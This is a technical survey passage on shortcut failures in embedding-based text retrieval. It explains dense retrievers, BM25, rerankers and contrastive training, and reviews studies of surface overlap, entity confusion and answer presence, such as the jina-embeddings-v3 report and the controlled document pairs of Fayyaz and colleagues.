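# Shortcut failures in neural text retrieval: surface overlap, confused names, yes-or-no questions and low-quality documents

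## How does an embedding-based retriever rank documents, and what is a shortcut?

Text retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a large collection that satisfy a query. For decades, search engines did this mainly by counting the words that a query and a document share. Neural text retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. A *dense retriever* embeds the query and each document separately, usually as one vector each, and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Such retrievers are now part of web search, question answering and AI assistants that look things up before they answer.

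Embedding-based retrievers also make characteristic mistakes. *jina-embeddings-v3* (Sturua, Mohr and colleagues, 2024), Jina AI's report on its embedding model of the same name, describes four failures in the model's predecessors. They ranked documents too high for resembling the query in form, confused names, returned documents that did not answer yes-or-no questions, and ranked short, uninformative texts above good ones. In each case the ranking seems to follow something that usually accompanies relevance rather than relevance itself.

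### From a question to a ranked list

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which established the usual design of dense retrievers, gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The passage that answers it states that the actor Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the films.

A tokeniser first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, then computes one vector per token. Each vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "rings" after "lord of the" gets a different vector from "rings" in a jeweller's catalogue. Pooling then reduces the token vectors to a single vector. jina-embeddings-v3 averages them (mean pooling), so token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would become (0.5, 0.5). Karpukhin and colleagues instead keep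 only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Real vectors are much longer, with 768 numbers in Karpukhin and colleagues' model and 1,024 by default in jina-embeddings-v3.

Documents go through the same steps, but in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, embedded each passage once and stored the vectors in an index built for fast nearest-vector search. When a question arrives, only the question still needs embedding. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

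$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a query at (0.6, 0.8), a document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a document at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the first document ranks higher. If all vectors have length one, as in this example, the cosine equals the dot product. The retriever returns the *k* documents with the highest scores.

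Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that there are more expressive ways to compare a question with a passage, but these would rule out the speed gained by computing passage vectors in advance. Because the document's vector is fixed before the query arrives, if pooling has lost the fact that Sauron is the villain, the retriever cannot recover it from the vector.

### Word counting, late interaction and rerankers

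The standard point of comparison is BM25, a formula that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a probabilistic model of relevance. It uses no neural network. In its common form, the score of document *d* for query *q* is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

where *f(t, d)* is the number of times the query word *t* occurs in the document, *|d|* is the document's length, *L* is the average length in the collection, and idf is a weight that grows with the rarity of the word. The constants *k*₁ and *b* control how much repetition and length count. With the values that Karpukhin and colleagues used (*k*₁ = 0.9, *b* = 0.4), take a word of rarity weight 1 in a document of average length. One occurrence adds 1.00 to the score, two add 1.31, ten add 1.74, and no number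 of repetitions takes the sum to 1.9. In a document half as long, a single occurrence adds 1.10. BM25 therefore rewards repetition and brevity openly, within a ceiling that anyone can read off the formula. For the question about the bad guy, "lord" and "rings" raise the score of the right passage, and "villain" adds nothing.

*Late interaction* lies between word counting and the single vector. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, skip the pooling step and keep one vector per token. For every query token their system finds the most similar token in the document, and it then adds up these best matches:

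$$\text{MaxSim}(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(q_i,d_j)$$

*A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes MaxSim as a soft form of keyword matching. If the similarity were 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others, MaxSim would count the query tokens that occur in the document. With learned similarities, "bad" and "guy" can both match "villain". The retriever can still compute the document vectors in advance, but the index must store one for each token.

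A *reranker* lacks that advantage. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, joined the query and one passage into a single sequence, ran it through the language model BERT and trained the model to output the probability that the passage was relevant. This lets every word of the query affect how the network processes every word of the passage. Because the network must run again for every query-passage pair, Nogueira and Cho applied it only to the 1,000 passages that BM25 had ranked highest. A reranker can reorder this shortlist but cannot add a document that the first stage missed. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) treats this two-stage design as established practice and uses an embedding model to supply the candidates for a second model to judge.

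*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever fetches passages and a language model uses them as additional input when writing its answer. A wrongly ranked passage can therefore end up in the model's input.

### What the training objective rewards

A language model fresh from pre-training does not place questions near their answers. Developers teach it to do so with a *contrastive loss*, an objective that raises the score of a query with its relevant document relative to its scores with other documents, the negatives. The most common version is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats each training example as a multiple-choice question: which of these documents belongs to the query?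 With *s* for the similarity, *d*⁺ for the relevant document and *d*₁⁻, *d*₂⁻ and so on for the negatives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right choice. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects that probability, and a low value magnifies small differences. Sturua and colleagues set τ to 0.05 for the retrieval part of their model.

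Suppose the relevant document scores 0.8 and a randomly chosen negative scores 0.2. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16 and 4. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹²), about 0.000006, so the model learns almost nothing from this example. Adding a *hard negative*, an irrelevant document chosen because it resembles the relevant one, changes this. If it scores 0.7, or 14 after division, the loss rises to ln(1 + e⁻¹² + e⁻²), about 0.127, which is roughly 20,000 times as large. The training signal grows by a similar factor because it is proportional to the probability the model assigns to wrong documents, which rises from 0.0006% to 12%.

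Much of training uses random negatives because hard ones take more effort to find. The random ones usually come from the training batch itself. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) explains that in a batch of *b* queries, each with its own relevant document, every query gets *b* − 1 *in-batch negatives*, which are the other queries' documents. Even many easy negatives produce little loss. In a batch of 128, if all 127 negatives score 0.2, the loss is only about 0.0008.

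The loss formula uses only the scores, not how the model produced them. Suppose a model arrives at 0.8 and 0.2 from shared words alone. A random Wikipedia passage rarely mentions *The Lord of the Rings*, so shared words distinguish it from the right passage as well as understanding the plot would, and the loss is 0.000006 either way. Once any cue separates relevant documents from random ones, training has almost nothing left to correct. *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark in which the useful document is not the one closest in topic, hypothesizes that strong retrievers score low for a similar reason: in-batch negatives are mostly unrelated to the query, so closeness of meaning remains the dominant signal.

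### How researchers score a ranking

Four measures recur in this literature, and *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) gives current definitions of them. They differ in how they score, for example, a retriever that ranks the only two documents relevant to a query second and fifth.

| Measure | What it computes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 1 if the top document is relevant, otherwise 0 | 0 |
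| Recall at *k* | Share of all relevant documents that appear in the top *k* | At *k* = 3: 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Mean average precision (mAP) | Precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged per query and then over all queries | (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45; with a second query that scores 1, the mean is 0.725 |
| nDCG at 10 | Each relevant document in the top ten counts 1/log₂(rank + 1); the sum is divided by the best possible sum | (0.63 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.62 |

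nDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It can also handle grades of relevance, in which case a highly relevant document counts for more than a marginal one. When a query has only one relevant document, average precision is one divided by that document's rank: 0.5 for second place, about 0.09 for eleventh.

The choice of measure affects which failures are visible. If a misleading document ranks first and the right one ranks second, precision at 1 is zero while recall at 10 is perfect.

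### What a shortcut is

The idea of a shortcut comes from machine learning in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but it can only guess when the researchers move the shapes, because it learned to use location. The training pictures gave no evidence that shape was the intended rule, since shape and location fit them equally well.

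Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, in which a model fails on new examples even when they come from the same source as the training data. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on such examples, so exposing the shortcut requires examples in which someone has deliberately broken the link between the cue and the answer.

In retrieval, a shortcut is a cue that predicts relevance in the training data but does not make a document relevant. It misleads the retriever when an irrelevant document has the cue or a relevant one lacks it. Shared wording is the obvious candidate. Passages that answer a question usually repeat some of its words, so overlap is good evidence most of the time and does harm only when the retriever gives it more weight than the content. Other cues do not involve the query at all. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) describes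 how retrievers learn the textual properties of the kinds of document that annotators tended to mark as relevant, then prefer documents with those properties for every query. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) lists document length, the position of terms and a formal style among the cues that researchers have reported, and Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, add repeated names and literal matches.

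A retriever can also fail without any shortcut, because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model trained before a drug came onto the market has no useful vector for the drug's name, so it should choose correctly between a relevant and an irrelevant document about half the time. A shortcut instead biases the model toward documents that contain a particular cue. When a tester puts that cue into the irrelevant document, a model that relies on it chooses correctly in far fewer than half the cases. The two causes can occur together. A model that never learned that a villain is a bad guy can match only on the words "lord" and "rings".

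The vector may also be too short. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so four documents A, B, C and D would sit around a circle, and the two nearest to any query would always be neighbours. Of the six possible pairs, A–C and B–D could never rank as the top two, and moving the documents would only change which pairs are excluded. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but Velev considers it a basic weakness of single-vector retrievers that they cannot represent every set of top documents unless the vectors are long enough. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern, that an embedding may miss a particular entity or event even when the query is easy. Training data cannot remove a true capacity limit, but a shortcut should weaken once training includes enough cases in which the cue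 misleads. A single bad ranking is not enough to tell which of these causes produced it.

### The four failures in the jina-embeddings-v3 report

Sturua and colleagues compiled their list by examining the errors of the earlier jina-embeddings-v2 models, which were trained on similar data. They later built training examples to target each failure. Their definitions are short, and only the one about names includes examples.

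*Misleading syntactic similarity* means that documents similar in form to the query rank above relevant documents that look less like it. Someone who searches for a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam might get a page headed "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" ahead of a timetable of morning departures to Schiphol. Jina AI reported that jina-embeddings-v3 gives the two flight phrases a cosine similarity of 0.9884. The word "syntactic" is imprecise here. Elsewhere in the report, Sturua and colleagues use "syntactic overlap" for a filter that removes training pairs when at least 80% of the words in the shorter text also occur in the longer one, which measures shared vocabulary rather than grammar. *Surface overlap* is a safer name that covers both lexical overlap (shared words) and syntactic overlap (shared sentence structure).

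*Misinterpretation of named entities* means that the model fails to recognise a name and accepts a partial match. In the report's example, a query about "Sofia Albert" retrieves "Albert Stone". According to Sturua and colleagues, the problem is worse for names that are also ordinary words, such as the novel title *The Company*, which can be confused with the phrase "the company". The partial match behaves like a shortcut, but the failure to recognise the name could equally be due to missing knowledge or to detail lost in pooling.

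The third entry, *no understanding of polar questions*, concerns yes-or-no questions, especially complex ones. The model returns documents with related content that do not answer the question, so the misleading cue here would be closeness of topic. For "Did Mexico host the football World Cup before Brazil?", an article on the 1986 tournament in Mexico is on topic but does not give the answer. A list of hosts by year does, even though it does not contain the word "no".

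*Preference for low-quality documents* is the tendency to rank short, repetitive or uninformative texts that mention the query terms above texts that answer the query satisfactorily. For the query "how to descale a kettle", the text "Descale kettle: how to descale your kettle, kettle descaling tips" would outrank a paragraph that explains how long to leave the vinegar in. Sturua and colleagues explain that many embedding models measure only similarity and relevance, and take no account of quality. On this account, poor texts rank highly because the score does not penalise them, not because the model has learned to favour bad writing.

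## Do retrievers reward shared wording over shared meaning?

The first failure in the jina-embeddings-v3 report covers both lexical and syntactic overlap with a query. For the query "Who wrote the report on the flood?", the sentence "A flood ruined the report she wrote" has lexical overlap because it repeats three content words in a different structure. "Who sang the song about the storm?" has syntactic overlap because it repeats the structure with none of the content words. Neither sentence answers the query. Most experiments on this failure count shared words. Syntactic overlap is harder to isolate because a sentence that copies a question's structure usually copies some of its words too.

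### Training makes shared words prominent

A vector of 768 numbers does not show which words of the text shaped it. In *What Are You Token About?* (2022), Ram, Bezalel and colleagues found a way to read it. They studied DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, which started out as the language model BERT. BERT learned language by filling in hidden words, and it has a final component for this, the masked-language-modelling head, which turns a token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a vector *h*, the probability of token *i* is

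$$P(i\mid h)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot g(h)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot g(h)}}$$

where *v*ᵢ is a fixed vector for token *i* and *g* is a small learned transformation. DPR's retrieval training never used this head. Ram and colleagues fed DPR's finished question and passage vectors into it anyway and listed the most probable tokens.

The lists are readable. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the list contains "justices" and the correct answer, "nine". To measure lexical overlap, the researchers used Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search-engine questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took the tokens that each question shares with its gold passage, the one that annotators marked as correct, and left out stop words such as "the". After training, 63% of these shared tokens were in the top 20 of the question's list and 53% were in the top 20 of the passage's list, compared with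 16% and 8% for BERT before retrieval training.

Shared tokens also ranked higher in the passage's list than the passage's tokens as a whole, with a mean reciprocal rank of 26.1% compared with 3.0%. Since DPR computes passage vectors before any question is asked, it must have learned in training which words of a passage people are likely to ask about. *A Text is Worth Several Tokens* (2024) reports that text embeddings from large language models also align with key tokens of the text.

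These results establish that a text's vector retains information about which words the text contains and that contrastive training strengthens this information, but not that words decide the ranking at the expense of meaning. The words a question shares with its gold passage are usually what both texts are about, so a vector that captured the topic perfectly would also put "lakes" near the top for a passage on the Great Lakes.

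### Dense retrievers also miss exact matches

If dense retrievers mainly matched words, their rankings should look like BM25's. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, compared the two with rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here *A*_d is the share of documents that the two top-*d* lists have in common. Scores range from 0 for rankings with no documents in common to 1 for identical rankings. The researchers set *p* to 0.9, which puts about 86% of the weight on the first ten ranks. DPR's overlap with BM25 was 0.104 on NQ, 0.170 on TriviaQA and 0.078 on SQuAD.

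SQuAD's annotators wrote each question with the Wikipedia passage in front of them, so questions and passages share many words, and a retriever that simply favoured shared wording should do well on the dataset. BM25 put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 71.1% of the questions, but DPR did so for only 52.0%.

Chen and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of every NQ question. BM25 ignores word order, so its accuracy stayed at 62.3%, while DPR's fell from 77.4% to 69.4%. The researchers considered this drop significant, and it shows that DPR makes some use of word order. But DPR kept about nine tenths of its accuracy on the shuffled questions, so its success on short factual questions comes mostly from which words occur rather than how they are arranged.

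Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words!*, asked a narrower question: does a retriever find documents that contain a query word when that word matters? They measured how much a word matters with the Robertson–Sparck Jones weight, which compares the odds of finding the word in relevant documents (*R*) with the odds of finding it elsewhere:

$$\text{RSJ}_U(t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid R)\;p(\neg t\mid\neg R)}{p(\neg t\mid R)\;p(t\mid\neg R)}$$

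They then recomputed the weight, using the system's top 100 documents in place of the relevant ones. Suppose a word occurs in 90% of the relevant documents and 1% of the others. Its weight is ln(9 × 99), about 6.8. If it occurs in only half of the system's top 100 and still in 1% of the rest, the system's weight is ln(1 × 99), about 4.6. The difference of −2.2 means the system returns too few documents containing the word.

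For a query about whether *Legionella pneumophila* causes pneumonia, the weight of "legionella" was 14.85. BM25's ranking gave it 15.08, ColBERT's 13.65 and a standard dense retriever's only 10.63. The neural models had trained on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries and web passages that may itself favour shared wording. In every neural model, words that appeared in fewer than ten of the more than 500,000 training queries fared worse than familiar words of similar importance. On queries with such a rare word, BM25's nDCG at 10 was 0.10 higher than on queries with an important familiar word, while the standard dense retriever's was 0.27 lower and ColBERT's 0.38 lower. The comparison covers only 37 queries with rare words and 55 with familiar ones. Still, ColBERT did worse on rare words even though it does not pool its token vectors, so pooling cannot be the only reason rare words go unmatched.

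### Why both findings can be true

Ram and colleagues find that shared words dominate the vectors, while Chen and Formal and their colleagues find that dense retrievers fail to match words. These findings are compatible because they can involve different words. BM25 counts every query word, whereas a dense retriever learns during training which words to represent in the vector and has little basis for including a word that was rarely useful in training.

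Ram and colleagues found that, for "Where was Michael Jack born?", DPR missed a passage whose title contained "Michael". The token "michael" ranked low in the passage's token list, a failure they call token amnesia. Among questions where BM25 had found a correct passage in its top five, the words shared by the question and passage ranked much lower in the token lists when DPR missed the passage than when it found it.

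Their repair was to add a weighted sum of word vectors, with more weight for rarer words, to each question and passage embedding. On NQ, which DPR had trained on, top-20 accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.4%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about often obscure names, it rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, still below BM25's 71.4%. The original embeddings lacked information about which exact words a text contained, mostly on questions unlike those in the training data.

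Single-vector retrievers can also learn to match words. Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPR's architecture on 37 million Wikipedia sentences, using BM25's top results as the right answers. Its overlap with BM25 on NQ was 0.508, about five times DPR's, and shuffling the words in each question lowered its score by 0.1 points. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) recovered word-like information from existing retrievers without retraining them. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each token vector as a few active features out of 32,768, and ran BM25 on the features as if they were words. For both single-vector retrievers they tested, this ranked documents better than the retriever's own cosine similarity. Some of the word information that retrievers seem to have forgotten is therefore lost only when they reduce their token vectors to a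 single score.

A low overlap with BM25 therefore does not rule out that dense retrievers favour shared wording. They could ignore "legionella" and still rank a passage too highly because it repeats the query's more familiar words. Testing this requires cases in which the wrong text shares more words with the query than the right one does.

### When the wrong passage shares more words

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three sentences: an anchor, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and a distractor that keeps many of its words but changes the meaning. For the anchor "The committee approved the plan", the paraphrase might be "The panel gave the proposal its consent" and the distractor "The committee rejected the plan". Distractors received inflated similarity scores at every depth of the models tested. Metric learning, which includes contrastive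 training, reduced the effect but did not remove it. However, the test measures similarity of meaning rather than relevance, and a search engine might reasonably return the distractor to someone asking about the committee's plan. Fayyaz and colleagues tested relevance more directly with controlled pairs of documents and found a bias toward literal matches.

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for the same conflict in existing datasets. They cite the "misleading syntactic similarity" described in the jina-embeddings-v3 report, but they measure shared words. Because they test rerankers, a fixed document vector cannot have caused the errors.

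They tested six rerankers, including the commercial Cohere model, the open BGE model and OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was given numbered passages and asked to rank them. The queries came from three datasets. NQ has 3,759 questions, with an average of 16 passages each. LitQA2 has 124 questions about biomedical papers, with 145 passages each. DRUID has 875 claims that fact-checkers had examined, each with two to five passages from the web. A DRUID passage is gold if it contains enough information to support or refute the claim. The table gives precision at 1.

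| Reranker | NQ | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On NQ, every reranker beat BM25, with GPT-4o ahead by 39 points. On DRUID, the best reranker beat BM25 by only 7 points, and Jina base scored slightly below BM25. The GPT-4o models scored low on LitQA2, probably because there were too many passages to fit into one prompt.

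Hagström and colleagues then rescored the same rankings, using BM25's scores instead of the human labels to define which passages were relevant. On DRUID, all six rerankers scored higher this way. BGE, for example, scored 0.73 against the human labels and 0.88 against BM25. The gap probably overstates how much the rerankers favor shared wording, because the BM25 standard seems to count more passages as relevant than just BM25's first choice, which makes it easier to meet. On the claims where BM25's first choice is wrong, GPT-4o mini's two scores add up to more than 1, which would be impossible if only that choice counted as relevant.

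The more informative analysis sorts queries by how misleading their wording is. For a similarity measure *S*, the researchers define

$$D_S=\max_{\text{gold}}S(q,p)-\max_{\text{not gold}}S(q,p)$$

Suppose a claim has two gold passages with BM25 scores of 2.1 and 1.4 and two wrong passages, or distractors, with scores of 3.0 and 0.5. Then *D* is 2.1 − 3.0 = −0.9. A negative value means that some distractor shares more wording with the query than any gold passage does.

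BGE's precision fell sharply on queries with *D* below −0.5, from 0.85 to 0.31 on NQ, from 0.92 to 0.47 on LitQA2 and from 0.85 to 0.24 on DRUID. On these DRUID queries, a fifth of the dataset, the six rerankers ranked a gold passage first in 10% to 34% of cases. A DRUID claim has on average two gold passages out of four, so a random pick would be right about half the time if these claims have the usual mix. Scores this far below chance suggest that the rerankers use a shortcut, not just that they lack knowledge. On the other four fifths, where counting words works well, BM25 scored 0.83 and the rerankers did little or no better, scoring between 0.77 and 0.85.

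Two features of the data weaken the inference. DRUID's passages were collected with a Cohere reranker, so a neural model had already ranked every distractor highly. Also, some gold passages with low word overlap never name their subject, which makes them hard for any reader to recognise without the page title. Adding titles raised Cohere's score on NQ from 0.65 to 0.77, though GPT-4o stayed at 0.85. On DRUID, where titles are often missing or wrong, no reranker gained more than 4 points.

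Changing the prompt helped more. The researchers replaced the standard query, which was just the claim, with the question "Is the following claim accurate?", followed by the claimant's name and the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and it became the only reranker that agreed with the gold labels more than with BM25. The other five improved by 1 to 7 points. A claim alone doesn't specify what counts as relevant, and it is reasonable to interpret it as a request for passages that restate it. Some of the apparent lexical bias therefore came from an underspecified task.

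### Copied sentence structure

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ELITE*, come closest to testing syntax. They noticed that a question of the form "how many times has someone done something?" tends to retrieve dialogue that contains "how many times you have done this?" instead of passages that describe the person doing it. To test this, they had a language model write clues for questions about novels from the NovelQA benchmark. Relevant clues help to answer the question, while irrelevant clues copy its sentence structure but give no useful information. The table shows the mean similarity of the question to the relevant clue, then to the irrelevant one.

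| Embedding model | Character questions | Relationship questions | Span questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mxbai-embed-large | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.56 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.48 | 0.22 / 0.47 |
| jina-embeddings-v3, text matching | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.63 |
| jina-embeddings-v3, retrieval | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.20 |

The irrelevant clue was closer to the question than the relevant clue in ten of the twelve comparisons. For NV-Embed-v1 on two of the question types, even random sentences from the novel were closer than the relevant clue. Both exceptions came from the retrieval mode of jina-embeddings-v3, which embeds questions and passages differently. Its text-matching mode, which uses the same base model with other task-specific weights, scored the clue with the copied structure higher every time. The training objective evidently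 matters, because a model trained to detect whether two texts are alike will score a sentence higher if it is built like the question.

It is unclear whether structure is the cause. Wang and colleagues report no control for shared words, and a clue that imitates "how many times has she" will almost certainly repeat "how many times". A test that isolates structure would hold the number of shared words constant and vary only their arrangement. The figures are also averages, so they do not show how often the irrelevant clue would outrank the relevant one for an individual question.

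### The same problem in other words

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, use "structure" in yet another sense, in which two texts share structure if they pose the same mathematical problem or carry out the same task. They tested two recent embedding models, gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, using 500 competition problems as queries against a collection of 117,088. The correct result for each query is an equivalent problem in different words, lightly disguised on the easy tier and heavily disguised on the hard tier. The collection also contains near-misses that keep the wording but change the mathematics.

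On the easy tier, the Gemini model ranked the right problem first for 12.2% of the queries and in the top ten for 97.6%. On the hard tier, neither the Gemini model nor the Qwen model ever ranked the right problem first. Gemini ranked it in the top ten for 55.4% of the queries, and Qwen did so for 21.0%. In at least 95% of the errors, the problem ranked first had more surface similarity to the query than the right one did. In one case, a copy that differed only in a flipped inequality scored 0.860, while the true equivalent with renamed variables scored 0.821.

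The zero looks worse than it is because the benchmark includes near-misses designed to defeat surface matching. Both tiers also use the same collection, so on the hard tier, ranking a lightly disguised version of the right problem first counts as an error. The result still shows that two strong recent embedders rank by wording rather than mathematics when the two conflict.

For the second test, Rashid and Kellis used 336 records of a simulated household robot and 118 instructions, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A record counted as correct only if it showed the same type of task with a different object and a different container. Picking at random would succeed 14.1% of the time. The Qwen model scored 11.0%, the Gemini model 8.5%, and MiniLM, a small older model, 6.8%. Qwen had 13 successes in 118 queries, compared with about 17 expected by chance, and that difference could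 easily be bad luck. The two lower scores are less likely to be.

Although the models scored below chance here, matching literal words usually led them to sensible records. The Qwen model scored 75.4% when any record of the right task type counted and 17.8% when the object also had to differ. So for more than half of the queries, its first result showed the right task with the same object, which most users would be happy to receive.

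Rashid and Kellis tested a deliberately crude reranker that re-sorts the top ten results by surface similarity. It made the Gemini model worse on the easy mathematics problems. On the robot records, it moved a right record to first place in 26% to 36% of the cases where one was in the top ten but not first. Surface overlap helps when wording varies naturally, but it misleads when a test is designed so that relevant texts share less wording with the query than irrelevant ones do.

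Language models that read the query and the ten candidates together did better than the embedders in every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On the hard mathematics tier, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reranked the Gemini embedder's lists and closed 44% of the gap between first-place and top-ten accuracy, raising first-place accuracy from zero to about 25%. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 5% of the gap. A Gemini-family model wrote the disguised problems, which may have given Flash-Lite an advantage.

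### Changing the words of a query and nothing else

Comparing versions of the same text avoids most of the uncontrolled differences between datasets. *PTEB* (2025) has a language model paraphrase the texts of standard embedding benchmarks at test time. The embedding models' average score fell on 18 of 20 datasets, although human raters had judged the paraphrases highly similar in meaning to the originals.

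*What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested BM25 and nine dense encoders on Classical Arabic poetry, using two sets of hand-edited queries that each describe one poem. In the first set, for a collection called Fann or Flop, the queries imitate a reader who half remembers the poem, and a third of them quote at least three consecutive words from it. In the second, for a collection called Diwan, the queries describe the poem's content in the searcher's own words. On Fann or Flop, BM25 put the right poem in the top five for 74.6% of queries and the strongest encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did so for 71.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Diwan, BM25 dropped to 39.2%, while the Qwen model reached 74.8%.

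One of the researchers then rewrote the quoted words in 79 queries, keeping the meaning, the proper names and roughly the length. BM25 fell from 100% to 64.6%. The Qwen model fell from 86.1% to 67.1%, jina-embeddings-v3 lost 25 points, and the encoder gte lost 38, slightly more than BM25. The target poems stayed the same, so the loss comes from the wording. Relying on the wording is not in itself a shortcut failure, because a remembered line is excellent evidence of which poem the reader wants. But the drops show how much a dense encoder's accuracy can depend on literal words even when the meaning is unchanged.

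Zouak and colleagues also tested whether better encoders depend less on wording. They replaced the verses in the index with prose explanations, which changed how many words each poem shared with its query. For each system, they correlated the change in shared words with the change in retrieval success. On Diwan, the correlation was 0.61 for BM25, 0.37 for the weak encoder LaBSE and 0.17 for the Qwen model. Across the nine encoders, the more accurate ones tended to have lower correlations (ρ = −0.73, p = 0.025), but this trend nearly disappears without the top three. They found no such trend on Fann or Flop.

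## Does a retriever notice whether a document answers the question?

A document can repeat a question's wording and name its subject but leave out the answer. To find out how much the answer itself affects retrieval, Fayyaz and colleagues built pairs of documents and controlled which facts and names each contained. They ran every test on six dense retrievers from 2021 to 2023 and added two other models for the hardest test.

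### From annotated facts to paired documents

The material comes from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with annotated facts. Each fact is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). An earlier version, DocRED, missed many facts that the articles state. Re-DocRED adds them, which matters because documents treated as lacking the answer must really lack it.

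Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a question template for each relation, so that "educated at" becomes "Where was … educated?". The head entity fills the gap, and the tail entity is the answer. They kept a fact only if a single sentence in the article stated it and named both entities. They could then move this evidence sentence, replace it or surround it with other text. Each test uses 250 questions, with two documents for each.

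| Test | Question | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer presence | What is the sister city of Leonessa? | Opens by saying that Leonessa is twinned with Gonesse | Opens by saying where Leonessa lies, then continues identically |
| Position | Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of? | The sentence about Sung, a South Korean professor, comes first | The same sentence comes last |
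| Literal match | When was Seyhun born? | Calls the architect "Seyhun" | Calls him "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Brevity | What series is Lost Verizon part of? | Only the sentence that names *The Simpsons* | The same sentence, then the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Where was James Paul Maher born? | The birthplace sentence and two that name Maher | The birthplace sentence and two that call him "he" |

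In the first test, a good retriever should score the first document higher. In the other four, both documents contain the answer, so a retriever that scored documents only on whether they contain the answer would score them equally.

The researchers subtracted the second document's score from the first's for every question and summarised the differences with a paired t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

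Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is 250. A value beyond ±1.97 is statistically significant at the 5% level. An average difference of 0.02 gives *t* = 15.8 if the standard deviation is also 0.02, but only 1.6 if it is 0.2. The statistic therefore measures how consistent a preference is, not how many places a document would lose in a real ranking.

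### What the five tests found

Dragon+ and Dragon-RoBERTa, the two strongest retrievers in the group, showed the clearest preference for the document with the answer, while Contriever preferred the document without it. Contriever was trained on unlabelled text, with segments of the same document as matching pairs, so nothing in its training distinguished a passage that answers a question from one on the same subject. The test slightly favours the other models, because the two documents differ by a whole sentence. "Twinned" is close in meaning to "sister city", so a retriever could score the document with the answer higher because of that word, even if "Gonesse" had no effect on the score.

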